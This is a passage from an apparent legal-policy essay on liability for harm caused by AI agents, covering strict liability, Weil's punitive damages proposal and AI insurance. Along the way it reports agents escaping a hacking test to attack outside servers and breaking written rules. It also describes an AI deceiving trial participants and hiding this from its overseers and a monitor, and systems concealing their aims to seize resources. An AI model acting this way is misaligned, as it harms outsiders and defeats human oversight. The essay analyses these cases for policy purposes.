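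The critics' case grew stronger after the testing incidents of 2026. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance nonprofit, says that several MEPs see a gap in the protection of people and businesses when large companies run harmful experiments. The withdrawn proposal would have filled only part of this gap, because victims would still have had to prove fault.

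In a parliamentary debate in October, the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak called for a new liability act that covers testing and development (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Such an act could help the company in Lyon if it also covered business losses. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. However, the company could not recover its €400,000 repair bill under the AI Act.

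## Bills that would make developers pay despite reasonable care

Under negligence law, a developer that has taken every reasonable precaution owes nothing, even if its AI agents then break into a stranger's servers. In October 2026, members of the US Congress proposed two measures on harm by AI agents. A House draft called the CLAIM Act would make the developer pay despite those precautions. A Senate bill would mainly make it easier to hold careless developers liable for hacking by their agents.

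### Two proposals in Congress

Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October. The bill would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, Wu reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026). According to Stanciuc, developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. If one of the fifty careful developers in the earlier example caused $50 million of harm, it would have to pay, even though isolating its test would have cost more than the expected harm.

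The claimant would still have to prove that the agent caused the loss. Whether the Act would help Hugging Face, or the rental businesses that relied on PocketOS, depends on whether the final text covers agents still being tested and purely financial losses.

Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October. It would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking law. The Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) describes the bill's main terms. A developer would face civil and criminal liability if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and did not adopt reasonable safeguards. Whoever runs an agent would be liable if they knew that it would recklessly cause damage or losses through hacking. The US Attorney General and state attorneys general could bring cases, and Murphy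 said executives might go to prison.

| | Draft CLAIM Act | AI Agent Accountability Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who could be liable | Developers | Developers and operators |
| For what harm | Harm that AI agents cause to third parties | Damage or losses from hacking |
| Would reasonable care protect the developer? | No | Yes, if its safeguards against hacking were reasonable |
| Status | Discussion draft | Announced on 1 October, not yet law |

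Lawmakers release a discussion draft to get comments before they formally introduce a bill. According to Targeted News Service, Hawley's office described the Senate bill as "announced", but Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, described it as introduced. The difference may soon stop mattering, because unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

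The Senate bill would remove the main obstacle in the lawsuits over the July attack, which is proving that OpenAI knew its agents were getting into other people's computers. OpenAI knew that its agents could hack, since it was measuring how well they did it. The dispute would be about whether its safeguards were reasonable, as in an ordinary negligence claim. The federal Act already defines "loss" to include the cost of responding to an intrusion and restoring data. If the bill kept that definition, Hugging Face could recover those costs without showing that the agents had damaged its property. But the bill would also have to override the Act's current exclusion of claims for negligently designed software.

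The standard of fault matters. Two days before the announcement, Hawley had described a bill against "reckless" design, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk, which is harder to prove than a failure to adopt reasonable safeguards. A lower standard makes sense for compensation but is more controversial for prison sentences. In *Elonis v. United States* (2015), the US Supreme Court refused to interpret a federal law on threats as punishing mere carelessness, but Congress can choose that standard if it says so clearly.

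### Judging the system as if it were human

A 2025 Rhode Island bill, S0358, would have required a developer to compensate people other than its AI system's users if the system did something that would count as negligent or intentional wrongdoing by a human, according to AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability*. The developer could be liable despite taking considerable care. The bill does not appear to have become law.

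Under this bill, a court would decide whether a person who invented a sighting would have committed a tort, regardless of how carefully Anthropic had tested its model before the model sent a false tip to the police. If the tip had led to an innocent man's arrest, he would have a good claim. The bill also includes a rebuttable presumption about the system's mental state, so he would not initially have to prove what the model "knew".

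The Rhode Island bill would thus supply the wrong by the AI system that vicarious liability requires, much as Lior's analogy to employment would. It would still be hard to decide what counts as negligence by a system that does work no human does. The bill is also less strict than a pure strict liability rule. If an agent running a power grid overloads a line because nobody told it that the line needs maintenance, a human operator with the same information might not have been negligent. The developer would then owe nothing under the bill, but a pure strict liability rule could make it pay.

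Other proposals limit strict liability to the worst harms. The Future of Life Institute (2026) published a model bill for state legislatures that would treat frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, as an ultra-hazardous activity. According to the institute's summary, developers would be liable without fault only for catastrophic harm, and start-ups, researchers and deployers would be exempt. Victims would have six years to sue after discovering their injury. Like section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, the bill would bar the defence that the model acted on its own. The attack on Hugging Face would almost certainly fall below the bill's threshold for catastrophic harm.

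LawAI proposes strict liability for developers and some deployers for attacks on critical infrastructure and for harm from biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. The proposal mainly addresses misuse, where the attacker often has too little money to compensate victims. It cites earlier federal legislation that made companies strictly liable for releasing hazardous substances.

### Reservoirs, poisons and explosives

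Courts created strict liability for dangerous activities long before anyone proposed it for AI. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), an English mill owner hired contractors to build a reservoir. Water burst through disused mine shafts beneath it and flooded a neighbour's coal mine. The mill owner had not been careless, but he had to pay because he had brought onto his land something likely to cause damage if it escaped.

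English courts now treat the rule as part of the law of neighbouring land, so it is a poor fit for AI agents that escape from a test and travel over a network. American courts have developed a broader rule for abnormally dangerous activities. According to Van der Merwe and colleagues, courts consider how great the risk is, how far reasonable care can reduce it, how valuable the activity is, and whether the activity is common in the community.

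A hacking test with the safety filters off fits some of these factors well, because few companies run such tests and a successful attack could do enormous damage. An assistant that books flights fits them badly, since millions of people use similar software and most mistakes are minor. In *Luthringer v. Moore* (1948), California's Supreme Court held an exterminator strictly liable when cyanide gas from a basement sickened a worker in a nearby shop. Many businesses needed pest control, but only a few specialists used the gas. A court could similarly treat training frontier models as unusual even though using them is common.

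It would be harder to show that reasonable care cannot sufficiently reduce the risk. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a tank car leaked thousands of gallons of a toxic chemical near Chicago. Judge Richard Posner refused to hold the company that shipped the chemical strictly liable because careful handling could have prevented the leak, so negligence law was adequate.

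Evidence that OpenAI could easily have isolated its test would strengthen a negligence claim by Hugging Face but weaken the argument that the activity is dangerous even when everyone is careful. Hugging Face could plead both claims, but each would undermine the other before a judge. The argument that care is not enough is stronger for unintended aims themselves, because developers do not yet know how to train them out reliably. But a developer that cannot remove an aim can often still limit what the system can reach.

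Strict liability also covers only the kind of harm that makes the activity dangerous. In *Foster v. Preston Mill* (1954), blasting at a logging operation frightened mother mink on a farm more than two miles away, and the mink killed their young. Washington's Supreme Court refused to apply strict liability, because people fear blasting for its flying debris and violent vibrations. For an AI agent, the corresponding dangers would presumably include break-ins and sabotage, but a court might not include a remark that upset a customer.

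Van der Merwe and colleagues think frontier AI could conceivably qualify, although courts are reluctant to extend the list. They also point out that courts seldom apply the rule to manufacturers whose dangerous products have left their control. A statute would avoid years of uncertainty over both points.

### Elephants and dogs

Animals are a closer analogy in one respect, because they have aims their keepers did not choose. The law can make a keeper pay without finding that the animal had a duty or committed a wrong.

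A person who keeps a wild animal is strictly liable for the injuries that its dangerous nature causes. In *Behrens v Bertram Mills Circus* (1957), a small dog frightened a circus elephant in London, and the elephant knocked down a booth and injured a woman inside. The judge accepted that this elephant was no more dangerous than a cow. The circus was still liable, because the law treats elephants as a dangerous species regardless of an individual animal's temperament.

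Under the traditional rule for dogs and other domestic animals, the keeper is strictly liable only after learning that the particular animal has a dangerous tendency. If a dog has bitten two visitors, its owner must pay when it bites a third, even if the owner had shut the gate carefully. Many American states have gone further. California, for example, makes owners liable for bites even if the dog had never shown aggression.

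If a court compared AI models to elephants, every developer would be strictly liable from the start. The traditional dog rule would instead make OpenAI strictly liable for break-ins that happened after it had seen its agents escape in May and June, however carefully it had repaired the package service before restarting the tests. The dog rule is an attractive compromise because the developer pays without proof of fault only for harm caused by tendencies it already knew about.

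But the dog rule would give developers a reason not to look for dangerous behavior. It is also unclear whether knowledge about one version of a model would carry over to the next. The rule depends on what the owner knew about a particular dog, and a developer might argue that each new version is a new animal. A court could answer that training the next version on similar data and rewards is more like breeding from the dog that bit people. Published research on cheating by agents from many developers might justify treating the whole breed as dangerous, which would bring the rule close to the one for elephants.

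The analogy has other limits. These rules were made for physical harm, so they would not naturally cover a false tip to the police or a fraudulent purchase. They also apply to the animal's keeper and usually not to its breeder. A developer that runs a model on its own servers resembles a keeper, but someone who downloads the model and runs it at home would probably become the keeper instead.

### How many tests should a developer run?

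Economists also have reason to consider strict liability because negligence law encourages developers to test carefully but does much less to discourage them from running too many tests.

Take a hacking test that has a 1% chance of causing $50 million of harm to outsiders even after the developer has taken all reasonable care. The expected harm is

0.01 × $50 million = $500,000

If the test is worth $300,000 to the developer, a careful developer liable only for negligence will run it because it expects to pay nothing. Society as a whole, including the developer, loses $200,000. A strictly liable developer expects to pay $500,000, so it cancels the test.

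The developer uses the same calculation to decide how many tests to run. Later tests are often worth less because the first ones resolve the most important questions.

| Test | Worth to the developer | Expected harm to others | Developer liable only for negligence | Strictly liable developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $900,000 | $500,000 | Runs it | Runs it |
| Second | $600,000 | $500,000 | Runs it | Runs it |
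| Third | $300,000 | $500,000 | Runs it | Cancels it |

The developer's benefit exceeds the expected harm by $300,000 with three tests and by $500,000 with two. Steven Shavell made the general argument in 1980 when he compared the two rules. A court can judge whether a driver was speeding, but it rarely considers whether the trip was worth making.

In principle, negligence law could reach the same result. Cancelling the third test would cost the developer $300,000, which is less than the expected harm of $500,000, so running it would be careless under Hand's formula. But a court would have to know what each test was worth to the developer. It could more easily criticise one conspicuous decision, such as restarting tests two days after a serious break-in, than decide that a company should have run 40 tests a year instead of 60.

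Strict liability leaves that calculation to the developer, which knows more than a court about the value of its tests and the precautions available. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes liability as a direct financial incentive to find risks and build protections before release. Strict liability also gives the developer less reason to avoid recording warnings, because claimants don't need them as evidence of carelessness. The developer's logs could still help prove that its agent caused the harm.

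In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) makes the underlying argument that developers and their customers get most of the benefits of more capable AI, while third parties bear most of the risk. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024), he argues that liability should play the main role because it directly addresses this imbalance. He disagrees with van der Merwe and colleagues, who consider tort law a useful supplement to regulation.

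### What strict liability could cost

The argument reverses if outsiders receive much of the benefit. Suppose the third test would also reveal weaknesses that other companies could repair, saving them $400,000. Its total value would then be $700,000, more than the expected harm. A strictly liable developer would still cancel the test, because the developer would receive only $300,000 of that value but pay for all the harm. Ramakrishnan's defence of negligence depends on cases like this.

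The problem may be manageable for hacking tests, because a government that wanted the findings could pay a developer $200,000 or more to run one. Ramakrishnan's doubts about subsidies apply more to released chatbots than to hacking tests, so the case for strict liability is stronger for the tests.

Kevin Frazier, a researcher at the University of Texas law school, argues that differing state liability rules would stifle innovation and put small developers at a disadvantage, according to Weil's reply to him, *The Case for AI Liability* (2025). A federal rule could reduce the differences between states, but developers would still face the cost of liability. A large developer can absorb a $50 million judgment that would bankrupt a start-up, so the start-up may need insurance that the large developer does not. But if a start-up's agent wrecks someone's servers, the owner suffers as much as if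 a large developer's agent had done it. The Future of Life Institute's exemption for start-ups protects new companies partly at the expense of such victims.

Developers that let anyone download their models would be especially exposed, because they may earn nothing from most users and cannot withdraw the copies, but would still have to pay if one caused harm. 葉 reports that more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban such models, arguing that they improve defences and transparency. If the companies are right, strict liability could deprive the public of many of these benefits. But users can remove a downloaded model's safety limits, and a developer that cannot correct a dangerous model after release has more reason to be cautious beforehand. A legislature could limit the developer's strict liability to harm caused by aims the model already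 had when it was released, and leave liability for later changes to whoever made them.

Deployers might also take less care if somebody else always paid. A shop could prevent $20,000 of expected harm to suppliers by spending $5,000 to have an employee approve its agent's purchases. If only the developer had to compensate the suppliers, the shop would save money by skipping the approvals. The usual solution is to let the developer recover part of the damages from a careless deployer. The Senate bill's liability for operators serves a similar purpose, though it covers only hacking and requires knowledge.

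The Future of Life Institute's bill would make it harder to shift costs in this way by voiding contracts that require other businesses to reimburse a frontier developer. Such contracts sometimes place the risk on whoever can control it best, but they can also place it on whoever had the least bargaining power. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* questions whether individuals and small businesses with little technical expertise should bear all the risk of errors they could not have anticipated. A rule that made deployers share the cost only when they had ignored an obvious precaution would address most of this concern.

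Doubts about causation would remain under any of these bills. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that someone whose bank password is stolen may never learn that an AI system was involved, let alone which one. Several companies may also have adapted the model or connected it to other software. Under strict liability, the parties would probably argue even more about causation, because the developer could no longer defend itself by showing it had been careful.

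### The administration's preference for lawsuits

The Trump administration favours liability but sees little need for new law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is for creators to be "liable for what they build and generate". Stanciuc reports that David Sacks, the White House's former chief AI adviser, also argues that existing liability law works better than new rules. Eastland expects this approach to lead to conflicts over who pays (*Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, 2026).

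At the White House on 29 September, AI executives signed a commitment to safety values that Trump called "morally binding", but an injured third party cannot enforce a moral commitment. At Hawley's hearing the next day, most of his fellow Republicans stressed the need to keep up with China, according to Roll Call. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, agreed with the administration that courts can adapt old liability principles to new situations. But he warned that hacking laws often require proof of human intent, and urged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable.

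Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), objects to treating AI agents as independent actors. At an event in Austin on 25 September, he promised to resist "this anthropomorphizing of these tools", according to *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026). Ferguson said that when companies claimed a system had escaped human control, records later showed that it had followed instructions. He wants to use the FTC's existing powers, possibly including those it uses against companies that fail to disclose data breaches.

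Ferguson's factual claim does not fit the July attack well. OpenAI had told its agents to hack test programs, and the agents described the attack on Hugging Face as out of scope in their own records. The PocketOS agent also broke written rules. But Ferguson's legal point does not depend on that claim. Software cannot be held responsible for its own acts, so calling an agent "rogue" should not excuse the company that built it or gave it access.

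That still leaves open when the company should pay. Brinsa points to Ferguson's dissent in a 2024 case against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. Ferguson argued that the supplier of a product with both lawful and unlawful uses should be liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use it to break the law. If he applied a similar test to AI systems that pursue unintended aims, a developer with no reason to expect the behaviour would not be liable. An injured company also cannot sue under the FTC Act, because only the FTC can enforce it.

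Gabriel Weil's warning that an agent could do something criminal by human standards and leave no one liable applies to this kind of case. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) calls for three changes to make AI companies answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks. He has proposed larger damages for near misses that could have become disasters. The man in the earlier example, who was jailed over a model's false tip, could still be left without a claim, even if the government insisted that the model was only a tool.

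## Harm larger than any developer can pay for: Gabriel Weil's proposal

Strict liability can make a developer pay for harm it took every care to avoid, but only up to the amount it has. A defendant that can't pay the damages a court would award is judgment-proof. A start-up may be judgment-proof after a fairly small accident, and any company would be after a large enough catastrophe.

### Why damages stop deterring

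A company worth $5 billion loses $5 billion whether its system causes $10 billion of harm or $200 billion, so it has no financial reason to prevent the extra $190 billion of harm. Ramakrishnan imagines such a company choosing among three safety programmes. If it does nothing, there is a 2% chance of a $200 billion catastrophe. The table shows how the choice works out for a strictly liable developer.

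| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm | Damages the developer expects to pay | Developer's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million | $205 million |

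The developer saves the most money by choosing the basic programme. The comprehensive one costs $190 million more but would prevent another $1.8 billion of expected harm.

Ramakrishnan considers this a reason to prefer a negligence rule, because a careful developer then owes nothing and so gains from taking extra care. That incentive works if courts require the advanced programme, since spending $50 million to avoid liability is cheaper than the basic programme's $60 million total. But if courts required the comprehensive programme, the developer would still save money by choosing the basic one and risking bankruptcy.

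Some catastrophes would also leave no working court, or nobody to sue. American law has trouble valuing such a loss. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil explains that in almost every state, damages for a death exclude what life was worth to the person who died. Taken literally, this rule would set the damages for a quick and painless human extinction at zero. Weil doubts that courts would apply it so literally, but he wants legislatures to change it.

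### Charging for the catastrophe in advance

In his January 2024 paper *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes making developers pay for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe too large for them to pay for. When a system causes a smaller accident that could have been much worse, the court would add punitive damages based on the catastrophe that the same conduct might have caused. He combines this with strict liability and compulsory insurance.

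Weil's main example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining, and hides this from its human overseers and from another AI system that monitors it. The participants fall ill and sue. The developer is lucky that the system revealed its unintended aim this way, and probably could not have been confident beforehand that it would do nothing worse.

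Suppose that releasing a system carries a 1 in 10 chance of a $10 million accident and a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The developer can pay at most $50 billion. If the catastrophe happened, the victims could not collect

$1 trillion − $50 billion = $950 billion

Multiplying this by the chance of the catastrophe gives the expected loss that nobody could collect:

$950 billion × 1/10,000 = $95 million

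The court can charge the developer for that loss only if the small accident happens, which it does one time in ten. The punitive award must therefore be ten times as large:

$95 million ÷ 1/10 = $950 million

Under this rule, the developer expects to pay $1 million in compensation for small accidents, $95 million in punitive damages and $5 million after a catastrophe. The total, $101 million, equals the harm it expects to cause. Without the punitive award, it would expect to pay only $6 million, so it would have no financial reason to spend $40 million on a precaution that halved both risks. With the award, that precaution would reduce its expected payments by $50.5 million.

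Weil's worked example leaves out the last step, which is to divide by the chance of the accident that leads to the award. In the example, a hundred trial participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, and the jury finds that the release carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. Weil multiplies that chance by the $1 trillion and awards $2 billion in punitive damages. That covers the whole risk only if a trial accident of this kind was certain to happen. If the chance of one was 1 in 10, the developer would expect to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk.

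His general formula can correct this. As Weil explains in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, a claimant's share of the punitive damages is

S = N × (C_P ÷ C_T) × (E_P ÷ E_A)

N is the expected harm for which nobody could collect damages. C_P is the claimant's own compensation, and C_T is the total payable harm that the developer could expect to cause. In the invented example, N is $95 million, C_P is $10 million and C_T is $1 million (a 1 in 10 chance of $10 million), which gives an award of $950 million. Weil also suggests measuring C_T by the harm the system has actually done. C_T would then be $10 million and the award would fall to $95 million, a tenth of what the developer should pay.

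The last part of the formula makes the award larger for accidents more closely related to the catastrophe. E_P is the elasticity, which measures how much precautions against the claimant's accident also reduce the catastrophic risk. E_A is the average elasticity across all payable accidents. If precautions that halve the expected harm from an accident also halve the catastrophic risk, the elasticity is 1. If they cut that risk by only 10%, it is 0.2.

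Suppose the system might deceive people or make billing errors, and each failure has a 1 in 10 chance of causing $10 million of harm. The elasticities are 1 for deception and 0.2 for billing errors. The punitive award would be about $792 million after the deception and $158 million after the billing error. The developer would still expect to pay $95 million in punitive damages in total, but would have far more reason to prevent deception.

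### Who estimates the probability?

Nobody can use the frequency of past catastrophes to check whether the chance is 1 in 10,000. If a jury put the chance at 1 in 1,000, the award in the example would be $9.5 billion, and at 1 in 100,000 it would be $95 million.

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, argues that courts would improvise widely varying estimates, and that developers might find good lawyers a safer investment than good safety research. Trout also doubts that courts could easily identify accidents that correlate with catastrophic risk.

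Weil expects each side to call experts, as in other technical cases. Evaluators could identify possible routes to a catastrophe, then test whether the system is capable of each and how likely it would be to take it. Adding up the expected harm from these routes would give a minimum for N, since the evaluators might have missed some routes. The jury would have to use the estimate a reasonable developer would have made before release.

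Weil also replies that regulators would need similar estimates to decide how strict to be, and would have to make them before seeing the system fail. Individual juries could be wrong without causing a problem, as long as they were not consistently wrong in one direction, because developers respond to what they expect to pay on average. This reply is fair, but it works best with many cases. The host of AXRP suggested that ten cases would be better than one, partly to even out differences between juries. Weil agreed that more would help, but said very few are needed in principle.

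### When there is no warning

The July attack on Hugging Face resembles the accidents Weil has in mind. A jury applying his proposal would ask what else could have gone wrong when OpenAI gave persistent agents a hacking test with their safety filters off. OpenAI could say that the agents' only aim was a passing score. Weil argues that a developer making this kind of defence should have to show that it had good reason, before the accident, to be confident that the system's aims were so narrow.

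A developer might also prevent the embarrassing small accidents without reducing the large risk. Weil acknowledges this danger in a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* and relies on the elasticity term to deal with it. The award also rises as the small accident becomes less likely, provided the jury knows the probabilities. If the developer halves the chance of the small accident to 1 in 20 but does nothing about the catastrophe, the award doubles to $1.9 billion and the developer still expects to pay $95 million.

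However, this adjustment has a limit, because the developer can pay only $50 billion. If the chance of the small accident is below about 1 in 526, the required punitive award exceeds that amount. At 1 in 1,000, it would be $95 billion. The developer would then be judgment-proof against the punitive damages as well as the catastrophe.

A system that hides its aims until it can do enormous damage is therefore the worst case for the proposal. It may behave well during testing and ordinary use, so there may be no small accident after which a court could charge the developer for the larger risk. Weil replies that such a system may have to act early, because its developer could change its aims in the next round of training. It may also try to seize resources and fail, or a slightly different version may misbehave more openly. Weil adds that the prospect of an award can influence developers who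 think an accident is likely, even if none happens.

These replies are reasons to think a warning is more likely, but not to expect one from every dangerous system. In *The limits of liability*, Weil concedes that his method would not work for catastrophic risks that are unlikely to produce warnings, and he wants other policies for those.

### Constitutional limits on the award

Courts usually award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness. California requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. Weil thinks claimants could seldom prove such conduct after an AI accident. Ramakrishnan is less pessimistic about claimants' chances of winning punitive damages over the most dangerous releases. He thinks a developer that defended itself by arguing that it had been unable to reduce the risk would invite a punitive award for releasing the model anyway.

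The US Constitution's due process guarantee also limits the size of punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), a Utah couple won $1 million in compensation from their insurer and $145 million in punitive damages. The Supreme Court overturned the punitive award and said that few awards would be constitutional if their ratio to compensation exceeded single digits. The ratio is 95 to 1 in the invented example and 200 to 1 in Weil's clinical trial. If a court capped punitive damages at nine times the $10 million compensation, or $90 million, the developer's expected punitive payment would be $9 million, less than a tenth of the $95 million it should expect to pay.

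Weil notes that some precedents support high multiples. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), the Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on top of $19,000 in compensation. The main opinion used reasoning close to Weil's. It considered the harm that might have happened, and gave the example of a man who fires a gun into a crowd but breaks only a $10 pair of glasses.

But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people outside the lawsuit. It also explained that the potential harm in its earlier cases was harm to the claimant. Weil's award depends mainly on potential harm to everyone else, because a trial participant was never personally at risk of losing a trillion dollars.

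Weil thinks courts are unlikely to make such a large change, so he looks mainly to legislatures. A statute could remove the requirement of malice and specify what companies might have to pay. This would address the due process concern about fair notice, but it would not clearly answer the objection from *Philip Morris*. Weil acknowledges that legislatures almost never make it easier to sue, though he argues that his plan may look moderate compared with a ban on the most powerful models.

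### What insurers will cover

Only a legislature could impose the insurance requirement. Weil was still advocating cover that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities at a talk in February, announced in Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026). A developer could not release a model unless an insurer agreed to cover the developer or investors put up enough money.

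Insurance would make the developer pay for the risk before anything went wrong. It could also correct for overconfidence. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that the companies most eager to release models may be those that most underestimate the danger. An insurer would have a reason to judge the danger more carefully, because it would lose money if it underestimated it too.

Insurers currently offer far less coverage than the proposal would need. Weil told AXRP that policies tend to stop at around $10 billion. In the invented example, a $10 billion policy would let victims collect $60 billion instead of $50 billion after a catastrophe, but it would reduce the punitive award only from $950 million to $940 million.

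OpenAI's actual cover was much smaller. Insurance Journal (2025) relayed a newspaper report that the company had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though one person familiar with the policy put the amount much lower. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said insurers lacked "enough capacity" for model providers. OpenAI had considered setting aside investors' money to insure itself.

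Insurers find AI difficult partly because one fault can affect many customers at once. Car insurers can use premiums from all their drivers to pay for the few who crash on any given day. But if thousands of businesses run agents on the same model, a faulty update could cause losses for all of them. Rosanes, in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, describes a scenario in a report by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company in which a severe event causes about $100 billion in direct losses. The report also estimates that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may be in "silent" cover, under policies that neither mention AI nor exclude it. The company sells insurance for AI agents and would benefit if businesses bought specialist policies.

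Many insurers are responding with exclusions. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three standard clauses that insurers are increasingly asking state regulators to let them use. The broadest removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI from a business's general liability policy. *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* (Dubose and Van Houten, 2026) quotes an even broader clause, used by some insurers, that excludes any claim "in any way involving" the customer's actual or alleged use of generative AI. A business with an exclusion still owes the same amount, but the injured person depends on whatever money the business has.

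Insurance brokers have objected to broad AI exclusions. Saini (2026) reports in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* that John Doyle, who runs the broker Marsh, expects "real confusion" and has seen very few claims so far. A colleague of Doyle's argued that AI will be impossible to separate from the other causes of many losses. For example, if an AI agent with a valid password disrupts a business, the insurer and the customer could argue about whether the cause was AI, poor security or an ordinary mistake.

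Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) reported in November on a new, separate policy for American businesses that deploy AI agents. Such insurance could help a small company like PocketOS pay its customers after an agent destroys their bookings, but it does little about a catastrophe caused by a leading developer. In *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, Lior, who advises an insurer, told Douglas that the industry normally fixes silent cover only after a major loss, and that she expects one soon.

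### The nuclear bargain

Nuclear power companies had a similar problem in the 1950s, when private insurers would cover only $60 million per plant. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators to carry insurance, added $500 million of government cover and capped liability for an accident at the sum of the two. Congress later replaced most of the government's share with a pool that every operator must pay into after a serious accident at any plant.

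This arrangement guarantees victims some money and lets the industry operate, but the public bears the losses above the cap. If the law capped the developer's liability at $10 billion in the invented example, the developer's expected payment for the catastrophe would be $1 million, and the public would bear the other $99 million of the expected loss.

Weil therefore rejects the Act as a model for AI. He thinks a cap makes sense if liability is mainly meant to compensate victims, but not if it is mainly meant to prevent catastrophes. Regulators also know how to make a nuclear plant safe, so they can make up for the weaker incentive under a cap. Nobody yet knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI systems safe.

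Trout criticizes how the government set the fees for its nuclear cover. It multiplied a plant's maximum power output by a fixed number, so an operator couldn't lower the fee by running the plant more carefully.

Trout would instead charge AI developers a fee based on risk before each large training run. In the invented example, the developer would pay $95 million in advance instead of facing a 1 in 10 chance of owing $950 million under Weil's rule. The expected payment would be the same. The fee would not depend on a warning accident or on the constitutional limits on punitive damages, so it could cover systems that hide their aims.

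Somebody would still have to estimate the risk. Trout proposes regularly surveying experts, including the developers. Respondents would also predict one another's answers, and the survey would pay more for answers that turned out to be more common than predicted. In theory, this rewards honesty. Developers would have a reason to understate the danger, so Trout suggests leaving a developer's answer out when calculating its own fee. Trout accepts that the method needs more testing. It would fail if most experts were wrong in the same way.

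The fees might not cover the harm from a catastrophe. Trout would spend some of the money on safety research, and acknowledges that governments would also be judgment-proof if the harm were human extinction.

### Rules before the harm

Van der Merwe and colleagues argue that regulation has to take over from liability when damages would exceed what a company can pay. For example, the threat of damages could not make the developer with $5 billion choose the comprehensive safety programme, even though the catastrophe would cost $200 billion. If a regulator required that programme and was certain to discover any violation, a fine of just over $145 million would make it the developer's cheapest choice. The developer could easily pay such a fine, because the regulator would impose it before the catastrophe.

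Ramakrishnan reaches the same conclusion, partly because liability can discourage developers from investigating risks. He thinks no change to the liability rules would fully fix this problem, and he calls liability on its own inadequate and "in certain respects perverse".

Weil replies that regulators don't know what to require. A rule can make every company adopt a known precaution, but it gives them little reason to look for better ones. A developer that expects to pay for all the risk it creates has a reason to keep looking, or to delay a release until someone finds a solution. Weil would accept some regulation as long as it did not prevent people from suing.

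His objection is strong for unintended aims themselves, since no regulator can order a developer to use a training method nobody has invented. It is weaker for containment, because a regulator who didn't understand why the agents cheated could still have required OpenAI to isolate its hacking tests and report every escape.

A system that hides its aims is difficult for regulators too, because they may see no fault to correct. They could still forbid its release until the developer produced convincing evidence that it was safe. Weil's insurance requirement could have a similar effect if every insurer refused to cover the system. But the developer could instead meet the requirement with money from investors, who would profit from the release if nothing went wrong.
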